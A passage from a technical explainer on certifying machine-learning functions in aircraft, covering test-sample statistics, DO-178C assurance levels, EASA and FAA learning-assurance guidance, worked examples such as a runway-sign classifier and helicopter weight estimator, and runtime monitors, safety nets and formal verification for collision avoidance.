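*n* ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images.

If the network misses no more than 10 per cent of those images, the developer can be highly confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2 per cent. This bound applies to the average, so the network could still miss every image of one particular sign.

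The required sample grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. A tolerance of 0.00005, which would suit an error rate of about one in 10,000, would require 1.5 billion images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a pessimistic estimate because it assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. Pai notes that other methods could require fewer images if their assumptions hold.

All of this applies only if the test images were not used to produce the network. A developer who sees the results, retrains the network and tests it again on the same images can no longer use the formula in this simple form. A bound based on the training images has to allow for every network that training might have produced, and for large networks it is often too loose to be useful.

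Independent samples are hard to obtain. A camera taking 10 images a second could collect 26,393 in 44 minutes, but they might show only a few dozen signs. If the developer used one image from each approach to a sign and an aeroplane met two signs per flight, collecting that many would take about 13,200 flights. Many of the images would still show the same signs at the same airports.

The samples also have to be *representative*, meaning they contain each kind of situation about as often as the aircraft will meet it. A test set with too little fog would make the network in the earlier example look better than it is. The bound would not cover later changes, such as an airport repainting its signs or an airline starting to fly somewhere with more snow. The developer therefore has to define the operating conditions precisely and show that the data match them.

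*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* describes reducing the problem by training the detector on every runway the aircraft will use. The detector then never has to recognise an unfamiliar runway, although it will still be exposed to new combinations of light, weather and construction work.

### A runway-sign classifier at level C

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, tested how far DO-178C could go with a network that finds and reads airport signs. They considered three uses for it:

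| Use | Level |
|---|---|
| Showing signs to pilots, who still look for themselves | D |
| Warning the crew, or braking, when the aircraft is about to pass a sign without permission | C |
| Guiding an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A |

The team had already built the first version and argued that it met the level D objectives. Level D suits a network because it requires no code coverage or detailed design requirements, so the developer can test the network against its top-level requirements without examining how it computes its outputs. Level C adds objectives about the internal design, which are much harder to meet with learned weights.

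For level C, the team added a second network. The two networks have different structures, were developed by different people in different programming languages, and were trained on images from different flight simulators. A conventional monitor compares their outputs and marks the result invalid if they read different signs or place the sign in different parts of the image. It measures overlap by dividing the area both networks mark by the area either marks, and rejects anything below 0.32. The team chose that threshold to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time. With this arrangement, each network needs only level D.

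The team then went through 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at D. They left out those that a network hardly affects, such as planning and the checking of source code. They counted 14 objectives as met directly and 4 as met by testing the trained model instead of the final program on aircraft hardware. They justified the remaining 5 by the two-network design, although their detailed list gives that reason for only four:

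- identifying requirements that first arise during detailed design;
- tracing the detailed design to the higher-level requirements;
- testing all of the detailed requirements;
- running every statement in the code.

These are mostly the gaps in tracing and coverage that affect any network. The project showed that a developer can build a level C argument largely from existing standards if the authority accepts a second network in place of the missing evidence. No authority approved the classifier, and the team did not run it on aircraft hardware.

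The argument depends on the two networks making different mistakes. Both had to meet the same data requirements, which covered three American airports, distances of 10 to 16 metres, and dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, but not night. If both networks miss a sign in the dark, they agree, so the monitor rejects nothing. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to expect some shared errors.

The data were also limited. The team's report linking images to requirements covers 552 simulated images, of which 48 show snow. Even if all 552 were independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that the true error rate is within about 8 percentage points of the measured rate, at the confidence Pai uses. For snow alone, the margin would be 28 points.

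Authorities might also reject the lower assurance level for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower one just because a learned component is part of a larger system. If EASA applied that policy here, each network would have to meet level C by itself, and the second network could no longer make up for the missing evidence.

Dmitriev and colleagues leave the self-taxiing version to future work and don't explain why they stopped at level C. Their plans include better ways to measure data quality, test model robustness and detect unfamiliar images, which would matter more without a pilot to notice a missed sign. Levels A and B also require more thorough coverage, which is already one of the weak points at level C. Authorities are not ready for such an application either. EASA initially accepts no learned components that include level A or B items, and the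 international committee writing a new standard has not agreed on guidance for them.

### Are existing standards enough at the lower levels?

Some certification specialists think the difficulties are overstated. A 2025 forum panel that included Kim Wasson of Joby and Robert Voros of Merlin, which develops automated flight systems, discussed common myths about AI in aviation. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe Concludes Aviation Experts* reports that one myth was that certification would need "a whole new set of assurance methods". AIAA's summary of the panel (2025) lists clear requirements, traceability and functional hazard assessments among the key points. Three of the four panellists worked for companies with a commercial interest in approval, and the fourth was from NASA.

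The best support for their view is a real application, a small network that Collins Aerospace developed to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. It is a level D function, since the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins used the FAA's existing procedure for unusual designs to agree on how the company would show compliance.

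Under that old procedure, Collins had to submit some new kinds of evidence. It had to describe the network's operating conditions, where its training data came from and how it was trained, as well as provide test results. In a presentation, the FAA (2024) likewise expected traditional software assurance to need changes for AI, such as extra checkpoints and amended requirements.

The two sides are closer than the word "myth" suggests. Darren Cofer of Collins sat on the panel and co-wrote the paper with Bezzecchi and Fabre, which reports that earlier industry studies concluded traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Both positions are compatible with keeping the existing process and adding evidence about data and training. At level D this may be enough, because the standard requires little evidence about a program's internal design and a failure does little harm.

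The disagreement becomes more serious as the consequences of failure get worse. Christensen and colleagues accept that conventional processes can work up to level C for selected applications, citing the runway-sign classifier, but consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give a more basic reason in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, a larger test set would not be enough to justify giving a network sole responsibility for a level A function.

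## Learning assurance and the rules being written for it

Developers cannot trace a learned function's weights to requirements and learn little from code coverage, so they need other evidence. *Learning assurance* is the planned work of producing that evidence, and it covers the data, the training and the model version that runs on the aircraft. EASA's stated aim was to open the AI "black box" as far as practicable, according to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback Initial Regulatory Guidance Machine Learning Algorithms Aircraft Systems* (2021).

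### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements lead down one side to design and code, and tests lead back up the other. A learned function needs two Vs in a row, which make a W. The first V produces a trained model on a development computer, and the second turns that model into software for the aircraft.

| Step | What goes in | What the developer must show | How it can fail |
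|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain (ODD) | The function's purpose, its assurance level and its intended operating conditions | The requirements are measurable, and the ODD covers the real flights | The ODD omits night flying, so no later step covers it |
| Data management | Recorded or simulated data with the right answers attached | The data are accurate and cover the ODD, and the test data are separate from the training data | The answers are wrong, or both sets contain nearly identical examples |
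| Training | Training data, a network structure and a method for adjusting the weights | The choices have reasons, and the records allow someone else to follow them | The network learns to recognise an airport instead of its signs |
| Verification of the trained model | The frozen model and unseen test data | Accuracy, generalisation and model robustness meet the requirements | A good average hides a situation the model always gets wrong |
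| Implementation | The frozen model and the limits of the aircraft's computer | The conversion changes the model's answers by no more than a stated amount | Rounding or simplification changes the answers |
| Verification of the implemented model | The finished program on the aircraft's hardware | It meets the same requirements there, within its time and memory limits | The developer relies on tests from a different computer |
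| Independent checks of data and learning | The data, records and results from the earlier steps | Someone other than the developer confirms that the work was sound | The checkers share the developer's mistaken assumption |

Developers usually repeat these steps. For example, if a model does badly in fog, they may collect more images taken in fog and retrain it.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this process to estimating a helicopter's weight in flight. No sensor measures this, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, using cautious figures. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show more accurately when mechanical parts need replacing.

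The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, used data from Airbus helicopters in service around the world. Their neural network estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, using 25 readings of each over about 12 seconds. The team assumed that the function would need design assurance level C.

### Requirements and operating conditions

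Nobody can write down the correct weight for every combination of readings, so the main requirements are statistical. One limits the *mean absolute error*, the average size of the mistakes:

*mean absolute error = sum of |true weight − estimate| ÷ number of estimates.*

It had to be below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, or 120 kg for a 4,000 kg helicopter.

A model that always gave the fleet's average weight might pass that test if most flights weighed about the same. The second requirement rules this out with a measure called R²:

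*R² = 1 − sum of (true weight − estimate)² ÷ sum of (true weight − average weight)².*

Always guessing the average scores zero, and a perfect model scores 1. The team required more than 0.8.

Neither measure distinguishes overestimates from underestimates. For a warning system, an underestimate is probably worse, because it makes the helicopter seem able to climb better than it can. A safety assessment might therefore need a separate limit on underestimates.

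The ODD starts as a range for each of the 14 parameters. Valot and colleagues give the examples of 0 to 90 metres per second for speed and 0 to 6,000 metres for altitude. The developer may have to narrow a range where there is too little data or the model performs badly. Written rules then mark an estimate as invalid whenever the readings fall outside the ODD.

One way to derive such rules from data has five steps:

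1. List the intended operations and the conditions that could affect the answer.
2. Find the range of each condition in the recorded flights.
3. Divide the ranges into bands and count the examples in each combination of bands.
4. Keep the combinations that have enough examples and acceptable errors. For the rest, collect more data or write a rule that excludes them.
5. Test the rules on new flights and count how often the function declares itself invalid.

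Suppose the records include hundreds of take-offs above 2,500 metres and hundreds above 35 °C, but only three that were both. An ODD defined by separate ranges for altitude and temperature would still include hot, high take-offs. Counting the take-offs at each combination of altitude and temperature would reveal the gap in the data. This gap would be serious because a helicopter has the least power to spare in thin, hot air, so an error in its weight matters more there.

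Checking every combination of parameters soon becomes impossible. Dividing each of 14 parameters into just "high" and "low" gives 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, combinations, nearly eight times the number of samples in the estimator's test set. So engineers have to use their knowledge of flight to decide which combinations matter.

The method can also make the evidence look better than it is. If the developer defines the ODD to fit the data, the data will cover the ODD even if the ODD leaves out flights that customers want to make. Excluding conditions in which the model does badly also raises its measured accuracy without improving the model. The first step therefore has to be based on the intended operations, and step 5 needs new flights.

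### Data and training

A data set should be both complete and representative, but these aims can conflict. A complete set includes every relevant situation often enough to test it, while a representative set includes each situation about as often as it occurs in operation. If an airport has fog 2 per cent of the time, a representative set of 1,000 images taken there contains about 20 foggy ones, which is too few to test performance in fog well.

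The developer can add foggy images, but must then weight each condition by how often it occurs at the airport. The network in the earlier example was wrong on 1 per cent of clear images and 20 per cent of foggy ones. Without weighting, its error rate on a set that was half fog would be 10.5 per cent, instead of the correct 1.4 per cent for that airport.

The labels in the training data need checking too. Helicopters do not measure their weight in flight, so the "true" weights used for training must come from another source. If they came from records that assumed a standard weight for every passenger, the network would learn that assumption, and testing it against similar records would not reveal the error.

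Dividing samples at random is also not enough to keep training and test data separate. Two samples taken a few seconds apart on the same flight are nearly the same, so if one goes in each set, the network is tested on data it has almost already trained on. Assigning each whole flight to one set avoids this. Assigning each whole aircraft to one set is stricter, because it also tests the network on a helicopter whose sensors supplied none of the training data.

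The developer chooses the network's structure, how to measure its errors and when to stop training. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights usually produces two different models. Test results therefore apply only to the frozen set of weights that was tested, not to every model the same method could produce.

A network's structure can make later checks easier. Valot and colleagues started with a common type of network for sequences of readings. Some of its internal values had no upper limit, and it used exponentials, which are slow to compute. They replaced the functions responsible with simple *clamps* that keep those values between 0 and 1. This changes the model's answers, so a developer may have to train it further to recover the accuracy.

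### Checking the trained model

The test set contained 2,110 samples that the team had not used for training. The model met both accuracy requirements:

| Measure | Required on the test data | Result | Required at 99% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| R² | Above 0.80 | 0.849 | Above 0.76 | Above 0.828 |

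The last two columns deal with generalisation to other flights in the ODD. The team used *bootstrapping*, in which a computer draws 2,110 samples at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates their average error. It does this 10,000 times and finds the range that contains 99 per cent of the averages.

Bootstrapping assumes that the samples are independent and representative, but not that the errors follow a bell curve. If many samples came from the same few flights, the calculated range would be too narrow.

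For a 4,000 kg helicopter, the average error of 1.9 per cent is 76 kg, roughly the weight of one passenger. Individual errors could be far larger. If 95 per cent of estimates were wrong by 1 per cent and the rest by 19 per cent, the average would still be 1.9 per cent, but one estimate in 20 would be wrong by 760 kg. For an alerting function, the developer would also want a limit on how often large errors occur.

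*Interval bound propagation*, a mathematical method, gave stronger evidence on one narrower requirement, that no internal value may become too large for the computer to represent. It starts with the full range of every input and calculates the widest possible range after each stage of the network. For example, if *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, then 0.5*a* − 0.3*b* must lie between −0.3 and 0.5. Repeating this through the network covers every permitted input, including those in no data set. This proves that the arithmetic stays within its limits, but not that the weight is right.

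The stability requirement was also meant to hold for every input. Changing all the readings by the smallest step the computer can represent had to change the estimate by less than a thousandth of its range. The team tested it on samples and calculated a 99 per cent upper limit, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Moving the model onto the aircraft

Valot and colleagues required the onboard program to produce the same output as the trained model, down to the last bit. If it does, the model's earlier accuracy results also apply to the program, so the developer does not have to repeat every accuracy test on the aircraft's computer.

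They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format on two types of computer suitable for aircraft. Eight matched the trained model on every test sample. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

The same effect appears with two significant digits. For 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6, rounding the product first gives 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, while rounding only at the end gives 0.09. The merged instruction is more accurate, but its results differ from those of the model the team had tested. Switching the same compiler to strict arithmetic made the results match again.

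The match on 2,110 samples does not prove that the answers agree for every input. If the samples were independent, it would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one input in 700 gives a different answer. As further evidence, the team generated the code with a tool qualified for aviation software and inspected the algorithm against the model's description. They also used a checksum, a short number calculated from a file, to detect any corruption of the weights.

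The program also had to produce an answer in less than a millisecond. The team measured running times on both computers, but a full certification project would need to determine the longest possible running time, including delays caused by other software sharing the processor.

In the last step, an independent checker re-examines the data. The checker might confirm that no flight appears in both sets, work out the right answers again for a random sample, and repeat the accuracy calculation. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no mistake, the true share of mistakes is probably below 1 per cent. But if the checker relies on the same loading records as the developer, both will accept any wrong weights in those records.

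### How much an applicant has to show

EASA's 2024 concept paper adjusts the objectives to the severity of a failure and to the function's AI level, which reflects how much authority a person keeps. Broadly, severity determines how rigorous the evidence must be, and the AI level determines how much of that evidence concerns people.

At assurance level C, a function that shows runway signs to a pilot needs evidence about its data and training. A function at the same level that steers an aircraft along a taxiway while the pilot supervises needs this too, as well as evidence that the pilot can tell what the function is doing, override it and recover when it fails.

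How much people rely on a tool also matters when the tool is used on the ground. In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone independently checks all its output. If people use the output in safety work without checking it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing an industry standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft, a function's effect on safety determines which objectives apply. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for an assurance level above C.

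That limit is a particular problem for aircraft without pilots. Removing the pilot can raise a function from level C to level A, as with the cargo aeroplane that lost its satellite navigation. The draft therefore often excludes the functions that would do most to replace a pilot.

### The documents and their status

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Machine learning at AI levels 1 and 2 |
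| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; consultation ended on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025; not law | General requirements for AI at levels 1 and 2 |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned for 2026; still to come in September | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning that stops before service, up to level C |
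| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 as a strategy | Principles and plans for AI safety assurance |

EASA's concept papers are not binding by themselves, though EASA can apply them to a particular project. The guidance so far mainly covers *supervised learning*, in which a model trains on examples with the right answers attached. Proposed Issue 3 extends it to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and receives a score for the results. Reinforcement learning is harder to assess by the methods above, because there may be no set of right answers to hold back for a test and because the system's own actions determine which situations it meets.

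EASA noted in 2024 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards *symbolic AI*, which works from written rules and logic. EASA describes Issue 3 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

EASA wrote the first rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA wants a framework that could later extend to areas of aviation the Act doesn't name. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it includes both supervised learning and *unsupervised* learning, in which a system looks for patterns in data without attached answers.

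AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA also wanted to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the consultation closed in March 2026.

The joint standard is also late. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

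The first issue of the draft standard leaves out unsupervised learning. Besides its written rules, the system planned in the helicopter project includes a second model that uses unsupervised learning to detect unusual combinations of readings, for which the weight estimator may be unreliable. The draft standard therefore covers the estimator but not the second model.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* takes a more gradual approach. The FAA expects its existing regulations on aircraft systems to be adequate for models that no longer learn, but considers its software and hardware guidance inadequate. It doubts that one guideline could suit every application, so it agrees on methods project by project and wants to start with applications where failures would do the least harm. For small drones, it suggests that level D may be enough even for some systems that could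 cause a loss of control.

The two authorities also treat ethics differently. EASA includes an ethics assessment, while the FAA considers social questions outside its authority unless they affect safety. Both would treat a pilot health monitor that works less well for some ethnic groups as a safety matter.

A more recent American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It covers research done between 2021 and 2024.

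### A traffic detector awaiting approval

Authorities can assess a learned function before the general rules are ready. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (April 2022) set a *special condition*, an extra requirement for designs that the existing code does not adequately cover. It requires applicants for machine-learning systems to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper. EASA set the condition because its code for smaller aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability and ethics.

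The best-known candidate for approval is PilotEye, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. It uses a neural network to detect aircraft, birds and parachutes in images from an onboard camera. The system can warn a pilot about a glider that other equipment would miss because the glider does not transmit its position.

In May 2020, Daedalean proposed a concept for learning assurance that EASA used in its first guidance. The company thus helped shape the method EASA would use to judge its product. Manufacturers often help write aviation standards because they know the technology, but their involvement makes independent scrutiny by the authorities more important.

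Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021 and at first expected it in 2023. By June 2025, the expected date had moved to the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). AOPA, the American pilots' association, reported in *Daedalean PilotEye* (October 2025) that the system had passed two of four audits and that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

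The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and said that work on civil aviation would continue (Destinus, 2026). Since then, there appears to have been no announcement that either authority has approved or refused PilotEye. Dubois suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system that warns of runway overruns might come before traffic detection.

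Daedalean has sought modest terms for PilotEye. It would be a level C system that adds to existing traffic equipment, and the pilot would decide what to do about each warning. If PilotEye missed a glider, the pilot would be no worse off than without the system, provided that the pilot kept looking outside. Pilots may do this less as they get used to the system, since people monitor reliable automation less carefully. Daedalean also planned a level B system that could land an aircraft in an emergency, and this system would need approval above the present limits.

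### Learning in service and retraining

PilotEye's network does not change in flight. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri in an interview that the company tests the trained network on separate data, locks it and then loads it into the aircraft. The FAA calls a fixed model like this *learned AI*, and one that continues to change in service *learning AI*.

A model that kept learning in service would conflict with the definition of airworthiness. An airworthy aircraft matches its approved design, and a network's weights are part of that design because changing them can change any of the network's outputs. The aircraft would stop conforming as soon as the model adjusted its weights, even if the change were an improvement, as with the stronger seat bracket made in a home workshop.

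A hundred aircraft that each learned from their own flights would soon carry a hundred different models. Test results from one would not cover the others. If one model developed a dangerous fault, the authority could not tell from a version number which other aircraft had it.

In principle, an authority could approve the way a model learns instead of each set of weights. The FAA suggests that this might need new regulations requiring, for example, continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification. It leaves the problem to research for now, because a model can learn something false and become less safe.

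For the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues limit the total size of the network's weights so that the program's arithmetic remains safe for any retrained set within that limit. But the limit does not ensure accuracy, because a network whose weights were all zero would satisfy it and give the same answer on every flight.

Retraining on the ground avoids the conflict with conformity because the manufacturer collects new data, trains a new version, then freezes and verifies it before any customer installs it. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version, so retraining is a design change even if the code stays the same.

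Valot and colleagues made such changes easier to manage by storing the weights in a separate file, so that new weights do not require new program code. A mechanic can check conformity by comparing the file's checksum with the approved one. This reduces the work of producing evidence about the code, but the developer still has to show that the new weights work.

European rules divide design changes into *minor* ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and *major* ones, which normally need EASA's approval. It would be safer to classify a retrained model by how its behaviour has changed, including any new errors, than by the size of the file or the number of altered weights, which are poor guides to whether the change is minor or major.

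Suppose a traffic detector gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong. Retraining corrects 120 of those errors but introduces 70 new ones, so the new version gets 150 wrong. It is better on average, but if most of the new errors involve gliders over snow, it may be worse for pilots who fly in the Alps. The developer should compare the two versions image by image as well as by total errors.

Frequent updates also use up test data. In the runway-sign example, checking one network required 26,393 independent images. To have the same confidence in all of *k* versions, chosen without looking at the test results, the developer needs

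*n* ≥ ln(2*k* ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²).

For 20 versions, this gives 36,794 images. The increase is small only because the test results do not influence later versions. If they did, the simplest solution would be a new test set for each version.

Data from customers' flights could supply the images, and would also show whether conditions have drifted from those in the original data. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean was not yet using customers' data this way but might consider it. The manufacturer would still need someone to work out the right answer for each image.

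### Can a good process establish good behaviour?

A developer could complete every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a model that fails in a situation nobody thought to include. Completing the process shows that people worked carefully, but it doesn't guarantee the model behavior that passengers depend on.

One reply is that learning assurance relies less on process than DO-178C does, because the developer also has to measure the finished model's performance. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based. The helicopter team, for instance, could report an average error of 1.9 per cent instead of arguing that careful training had probably made the estimator accurate. But such a measurement applies only to conditions that the test data represent, and the developer relies largely on the process to show that the data represent real flights.

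Conventional software has the same weakness, since nobody has shown how often level A software fails. But it has a long record in certified civil aircraft, and learned functions have no comparable record. EASA has also had to commission research, in a project called MLEAP, on how to assess generalisation, data quality and robustness, so some of the methods behind the objectives are new.

Authorities hope to build a record by starting with less critical functions. Suppose 1,000 aircraft carry the same learned function and each flies 200 hours a year. In 18 months they would fly 300,000 hours, enough to support the limit for a major failure condition if no failure occurred. The same fleet would need 15,000 years to support the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and strictly speaking, the count would restart with each retrained version.

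Experience at level C can therefore show whether developers' predictions about their models tend to be right, but it cannot by itself justify level A. Learning from this experience also depends on somebody noticing the failures, and a pilot cannot report that the traffic detector missed a glider if the pilot never saw it either.

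## Limiting a learned function with monitors and containment

No evidence available today would justify giving a learned function sole responsibility for a level A task. A manufacturer can instead limit the consequences when the function is wrong. *Runtime assurance* does this in flight. A trusted monitor checks the learned function, and a switch transfers control to a trusted backup before the aircraft gets into danger.

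The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. ASTM International, a standards body, adapted the idea for aircraft in standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. This kind of design can also supervise a person. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that takes over from the pilot and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

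### What each part has to guarantee

| Part | What it does | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Learned function | Flies the aircraft or gives advice in normal conditions | Little or nothing about safety, if the other parts work |
| Monitor | Compares the aircraft's state and the next command with a safety limit | It detects danger while the backup still has time to act |
| Switch | Connects either the learned function or the backup to the controls | It changes over promptly, and no fault in the learned function can block it |
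| Backup | Takes a simple, cautious action | It keeps the aircraft safe from any state in which the monitor might hand over |

Timing is the hardest part of monitoring. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. It travels another 10 metres if the monitor and switch together take half a second to respond, and its estimated position may be off by 5 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 65 metres before the edge. At 30 metres per second the distance is about 133 metres, so a fixed limit would be unsafe for fast flight or needlessly strict for slow flight.

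*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a backup that continuously computes a safe response, so one is ready whenever control switches to the backup. Normally the manufacturer proves in advance that the backup is safe, which is difficult if the backup is complicated too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The aircraft follows the main controller only while a calculation shows that the backup could still bring it to safety. Otherwise it follows the last backup plan that passed this check. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on the calculation predicting the aircraft's motion correctly, so the software that performs it needs to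 be developed to the strictest standards.

Under the ARP4754B rule for independent items, a manufacturer could develop the learned part of a level A function at level C if an independent monitor and backup are at level A. The draft machine-learning standard covers level C, so runtime assurance could in principle allow learned functions to be used in flight control. However, EASA's present policy on learned components may rule out the lower level.

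A learned function with a monitor still needs learning assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats monitoring and learning assurance as complements, because tests before flight show how the function tends to fail and where to set the monitor's thresholds.

### When the same cause defeats both

Suppose a learned function gives an unsafe output once in 1,000 flight hours, and an independent monitor misses one in 10,000 of these. If the backup always works, the combined rate is

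*1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million flight hours,*

which is the limit for a hazardous failure condition. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the unsafe outputs have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a sensor that supplies both with the same wrong height. The rate becomes

*1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/10,000) = about 1 in 100,000 flight hours.*

The system is a hundred times less safe and now meets only the limit for a major condition. A better monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught all the other unsafe outputs, the rate would still be one in 100,000.

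If the function produces one unsafe output every 1,000 hours, shared causes can account for no more than one in 10,000 of those outputs without adding more than one failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 unsafe outputs, with the monitor catching every one. Collecting them would take 30 million flight hours. A simulator could produce them much faster, but only from causes that somebody had thought to simulate.

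Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on design, giving the monitor separate sensors, power supplies and computers. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, describes a similar problem in nuclear plants. Their main concern about shared causes of failure in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A monitor with a few written rules differs more from a neural network than a second network would. But a gap in shared requirements could still cause both to fail, as with separately written programs.

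### Safety nets

A developer who already knows every wrong answer a network can give does not need a monitor to detect them in flight. Christensen and colleagues used this idea for their two simplified collision-avoidance systems, in which networks imitate large tables of advice. Their *safety net* answers each query in three steps:

1. It rounds the encounter (for example, the distance and angle to the other aircraft) to the nearest entry in the original table.
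2. It looks for that entry in a list of the network's known errors. If the entry is there, it returns the correct advice from the list.
3. If not, it uses the network's advice.

| | Turning left or right | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
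| Size of the list of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The team trained each network on the whole table, with no test set, because the aim was to memorise it. A poor network would still give a correct system, but with a longer list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that the corrected system fully satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation because it makes no errors on the table's entries.

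The method works only if the correct output is known for every input and there are few enough inputs to check them all. It therefore suits a network that replaces a lookup table or a slow but exact calculation, but not one that interprets camera images.

Rounding is a weakness even where the method applies. The turning system stores angles in steps of 9 degrees, so a rounded bearing can be wrong by 4.5 degrees. This error shifts the apparent position of an aircraft 10,000 feet away by nearly 800 feet sideways. Researchers count two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other at about the same height as a near mid-air collision. The original tables avoid some of this error by interpolating between entries. An earlier safety net, published in 2021, covered whole ranges of conditions instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds.

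The memory savings are also less impressive than they look, because the two systems cover far fewer situations than the real ACAS X. They take 4.8 and 222.8 MiB, against at least 4 GiB for a full set of ACAS X tables, and would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB. But a plain array with one byte of advice for each of their entries would take only about 2 and 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would shrink the climbing system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain array. The full turning system would have roughly 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in the demonstration, so the method's value at that scale is still unproven.

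### What proofs establish about collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers proposed replacing an early prototype's table with 45 small neural networks, which would take about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 neurons and scores five choices: continue, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left, or turn strongly right. These networks have become a standard test for *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to check every input in a stated range instead of testing a sample.

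In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that checked ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each neuron outputs its sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With 300 neurons, there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of these two cases, far too many to try. Reluplex made the problem manageable by considering a neuron's two cases separately only when it had to.

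Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) set a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 checks based on the same ten properties. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an individual ACAS Xu network breaks a property. That probability is closer to what a safety assessment needs than a yes-or-no result.

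Each of these results concerns a single decision. A network that always commands a turn when an intruder is ahead could still cause a collision if it commands the turn too late or reverses it a few seconds afterwards. Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires a *closed-loop* analysis, which follows the networks' advice and the aircraft's motion together.

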